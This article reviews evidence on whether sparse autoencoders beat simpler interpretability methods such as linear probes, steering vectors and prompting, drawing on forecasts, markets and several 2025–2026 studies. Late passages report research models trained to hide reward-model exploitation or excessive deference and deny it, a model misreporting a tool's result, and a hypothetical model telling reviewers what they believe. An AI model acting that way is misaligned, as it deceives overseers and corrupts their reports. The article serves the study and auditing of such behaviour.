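Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the next paper was the wrong thing to predict. If his team had good results on one of the eight tasks, it would probably write a paper about that task alone instead of waiting for more. It might also publish a scientific test of SAEs, a negative result, or a practical use not on the list. He therefore thought the eight probabilities should add up to well under 100%, at least for a paper from his own company, whereas Casper's added up to 165%.

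Casper answered that his total of 165% only meant he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the eight things on average, which did not seem too crazy to him. This is correct, because probabilities can add up to more than 100% when several of the events can happen together. But it does not answer Shah's point about how teams write papers. If each paper reports at most one success, the probabilities add up to the chance of any success, which cannot exceed 100%.

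Casper's scoring rule, which he planned to use again, would give a poor score to a paper of the kind Shah described. If the next paper fixed a harmful behaviour as well as fine-tuning could, and did nothing else on the list, it would have achieved what Casper thought most likely, and perhaps reached tier 4. But its score would be 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, nearly as bad as the −0.74 he had given Anthropic's paper in May. Casper partly conceded this, promising not to complain "too much" if the next paper did only one thing but did it really well.

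Casper worried that the rule was flawed because the eight events are not independent. But that affects only how widely the score might vary, and the average score is still zero if the probabilities are right. Shah's objection is more serious because it suggests that the probabilities were wrong for the event Casper had chosen.

Shah recommended predicting what would happen by a specific date. Another commenter defended the 165%, arguing that Casper obviously meant the next big paper and that a big paper would not report a negative result or a small application. But this commenter also preferred a date, because a prediction about the next big advance is not very informative if nobody knows when the advance will come.

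Two posts from March 2025 show how much the choice of paper could matter. LessWrong's index *Interpretability (ML & AI)* lists an audit of a model with hidden objectives on 13 March and Google DeepMind's negative results for SAEs on 26 March. The two gave very different impressions of the method. The index also lists the next post in Casper's sequence, *EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*, on 17 March. The title suggests that he had found something encouraging. But all eight predictions required results to be competitive with baselines, which a proof of concept need not be, so the title alone does not settle how he would have scored them.

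### Two public forecasts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, opened a market on Manifold where people could bet on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items on the May list by 26 May 2025. The work had to use a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, so results on very small models such as Pythia-70M would not count. Mowshowitz considered the first three items already done, so researchers needed to accomplish five of the other seven.

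At one point before the deadline, traders on the question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* put the chance at 16%. When the deadline passed, Mowshowitz wrote that he presumed it had not happened and gave people a short time to argue otherwise. He resolved the question as "no" on 2 June 2025.

This result is weak evidence about whether SAEs had become useful. Mowshowitz did not publish a check of each item, and the bar was very high, since the answer would have been no even if researchers had accomplished four of the seven difficult items. Casper's May probabilities imply less than a 0.1% chance of five or more successes among the seven if the items were independent, but he was predicting the results of a single paper, not a year of work by the whole field.

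The 63% forecast that Casper thought too low was for a question much closer to tier 4. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asked whether anyone would successfully use SAEs, or another form of dictionary learning, on a downstream task within the next year and beat baselines. A downstream task is one whose description doesn't need to mention interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Casper called the question a market on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and advised readers to bet on yes.

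His list of eight predictions somewhat supports that advice, since it implies a chance of up to 87% that a single paper would succeed at something. The comparison is inexact because Nanda's question allowed a full year and any downstream task, which made a yes more likely. However, a yes also required SAEs to beat the baselines, not just match them. It is unclear how the question resolved.

Nanda later said that he considers SAEs "actually pretty great" for generating hypotheses when researchers do not know what is going on in a model. But he said SAEs had done worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. These tools include linear probes and steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

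That distinction applies to Casper's most confident prediction, because a researcher fixing a harmful behaviour has to find it and then change it. On Nanda's account, an SAE could help a great deal with finding it, but once the researcher knew what was wrong, a simpler method would probably be better for changing it.

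## Tests against simpler methods since the post

The Google DeepMind team whose work Casper had anticipated reported in March 2025 that its SAEs had failed to beat the baseline. Other researchers have since run similar tests, and SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing things the researchers could already name.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and their DeepMind colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test harmful-intent detection, in which a probe had to predict from the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B whether a user's message asked for help with doing harm.

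They thought SAEs might do better here. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it can pick up quirks of its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter, so it should work better on unfamiliar messages.

The team trained its probes on 4,046 messages, then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) messages, which came from other collections and differed in kind from the training data. Some only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The team measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful message higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

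The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of message and 0.999 on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new messages of the same kind, but, contrary to the team's prediction, they were clearly worse on the OOD messages.

The SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so they may have lacked the concepts that matter in conversations. The team fine-tuned them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. It also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* instead of the original activations *x*. With the SAE that had not been fine-tuned, these probes did only 0.002 worse on familiar messages but 0.048 worse on OOD messages, so the SAE was discarding information the task needed.

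Smith and colleagues could not say whether better SAEs would fix this. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts. If it does, the SAEs may have missed some of them or learned them badly. The latents may also represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones.

The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still expected to use them to investigate puzzling behaviour. It said that this result alone would not have changed its plans, but several other groups had reported failures at about the same time.

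### Probing with bad data

One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, had tried many more tasks. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they collected 113 datasets on subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. They looked for conditions in which an ordinary probe would struggle and a short list of meaningful latents might help.

Their test simulates an engineer who tries five standard methods on a task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the engineer's options and checked whether the test score rose. With plenty of good data, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

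SAE probes did not help on average when training data was scarce (as few as two examples) or unbalanced (as little as 5% in one class). The researchers also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on training sets with up to half the labels wrong, and again found no advantage. In the same comparison on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, the SAE probes often did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

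Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic's probes combined information from the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the whole text, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%, which means that more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

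The lead researchers, who sign as Subhash and Josh, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that several promising results disappeared once they worked harder on the baseline. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement over time.

A commenter on their post doubted that even an ideal SAE would pass this test, because the researchers had used the same layer of the model for every task, and a concept might be easy to find only in another layer. A complicated concept might also need more latents than the probe was allowed. Someone who replied conceded that the choice of layer somewhat favoured the baselines, but doubted that it made a big difference.

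### Steering a model towards a concept

Probes only detect things. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also tested whether SAEs could make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the user's instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*).

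A fluent answer that includes the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction, it gets 0. This scoring penalizes the usual failure of steering, where pushing harder on the concept damages the rest of the answer.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
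| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE on both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues attributed the SAE's result partly to the automatic labels of its latents, which often miss more abstract concepts. Using labelled examples to choose the latent made detection much better but did not help with steering.

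Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels do help with steering. They matched latents to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On several of the sites, the SAE then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and therefore much better than difference in means, but it still did worse than prompting.

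The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main advantages of SAEs. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and as more useful for research than in products.

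### Did the tests ask the right question?

Marks, whose SHIFT method had done worse than word deletion, thought the DeepMind study had tested the wrong thing. The study tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and Marks saw only weak reasons to expect that. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He would accept a test in which a person reads the latents and rules some of them out, as in SHIFT.

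He also thought that when SAEs lose to an obvious method that involves no interpretability, interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people believed. He put most linear probes in that category, because people use them as classifiers without examining the directions they find.

Nanda answered that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Several attempts at useful tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many technical faults, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery. He wrote that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, finding uses for them should not be so hard. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

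Marks is right about the probes that use a few latents, but his argument does not cover the probes on the reconstruction. Those probes could use everything the SAE had kept and still did worse, so the SAE had lost information that a perfect SAE would have kept.

Marks wanted researchers to try interpretability where no data isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might learn to give the answer its human reviewers believe instead of the one it represents internally as true. The two answers match whenever the reviewers are right, and the reviewers cannot label the cases where they are wrong. Marks attributed most of interpretability's value to problems like this, and only about 35% to finding problems nobody expected.

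A commenter asked whether such cases would arise if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The gender bias that SHIFT removed is probably not such a case, since the missing biographies were easy to get. The example of the reviewers is harder to judge. Researchers could use questions whose answers they know but the reviewers do not, but they could not be sure that the model behaves the same way on questions nobody can answer.

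### Finding what nobody has named

The DeepMind study did have one success with SAEs. The team found that one of the latents that best separated its harmful and harmless messages seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless messages included questions, so a probe could have done well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and similar clues before the final tests, and removing them presumably helped the linear probes too.

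Simpler methods can find such clues too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended with a full stop more often. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that punctuation activated it most, which could have led them to the same conclusion. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE much easier to use, because websites already offer labelled latents. They also thought the ordinary probe might miss the second or third most important clue. Nobody has yet timed people using the two methods.

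Anthropic tried a harder kind of discovery in March 2025. It trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this behavior. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. All three had access to an SAE, but they also had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only send messages to the model, so its failure does not show that the others succeeded because of the SAE.

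The researchers also tried semantic search, which finds training data passages close in meaning to a query. Marks, who worked on the experiment, called it a good baseline and said it showed that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction as Nanda in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. This distinction would explain the failures in probing and steering, where the researcher names the concept in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind study similarly compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Clustering is useful for a first look at data, but it often doesn't produce the groups a researcher wants. The commenter added that it was unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that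 don't need access to the model or an expensive SAE.

### SAEs with random parts

SAE researchers often judge their work by other measures, such as whether people or language models can describe what a latent responds to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether those measures can distinguish a properly trained SAE from a partly random one. To make the partly random one, they gave each latent a random direction and forced it to stay near that direction during training.

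These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, on how well a description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in a model without disturbing others.

"Near" was a loose requirement, however, because the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction of length 1 can meet this with a component of 0.8 along its random start and a perpendicular, learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, and the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

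Detection scores barely fell even then. At one setting, an SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as a normal one. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. They compared SAEs only with weakened SAEs, so the results are little evidence of whether another method would do a practical job better. But they mean that good scores on these measures cannot replace that comparison.

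### Model internals in use

By December 2025, Nanda's team was explicitly advising researchers, as part of its pragmatic approach, to start with the simplest method that might work and turn to complicated ones only if it fails. This policy makes a baseline part of every project, but it does not show that any method works.

Linear probes, the baseline in the harmful-intent study, are now used in products. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported using probes to watch for misuse in public versions of Gemini. Its researchers compared probes with language models prompted to do the same job, and got the best accuracy for the cost by combining the two. Anthropic reported the same month that linear probes had helped make its defences against misuse cheaper.

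These probes perform a useful task and have been compared with a baseline, but it is doubtful that they count as mechanistic interpretability. Marks would exclude them, and Casper's reason for rejecting representation fine-tuning also applies to them.

The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 has clearer examples of mechanistic interpretability. The company used SAE latents, among other methods, to investigate odd behaviour, such as the model misreporting a result that a tool had calculated. These were case studies, so they do not show how much an investigator could have learned from the model's outputs alone.

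*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools that read a model's internals with simpler methods, though on faults that researchers planted. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that wrote many varied prompts and examined the answers.
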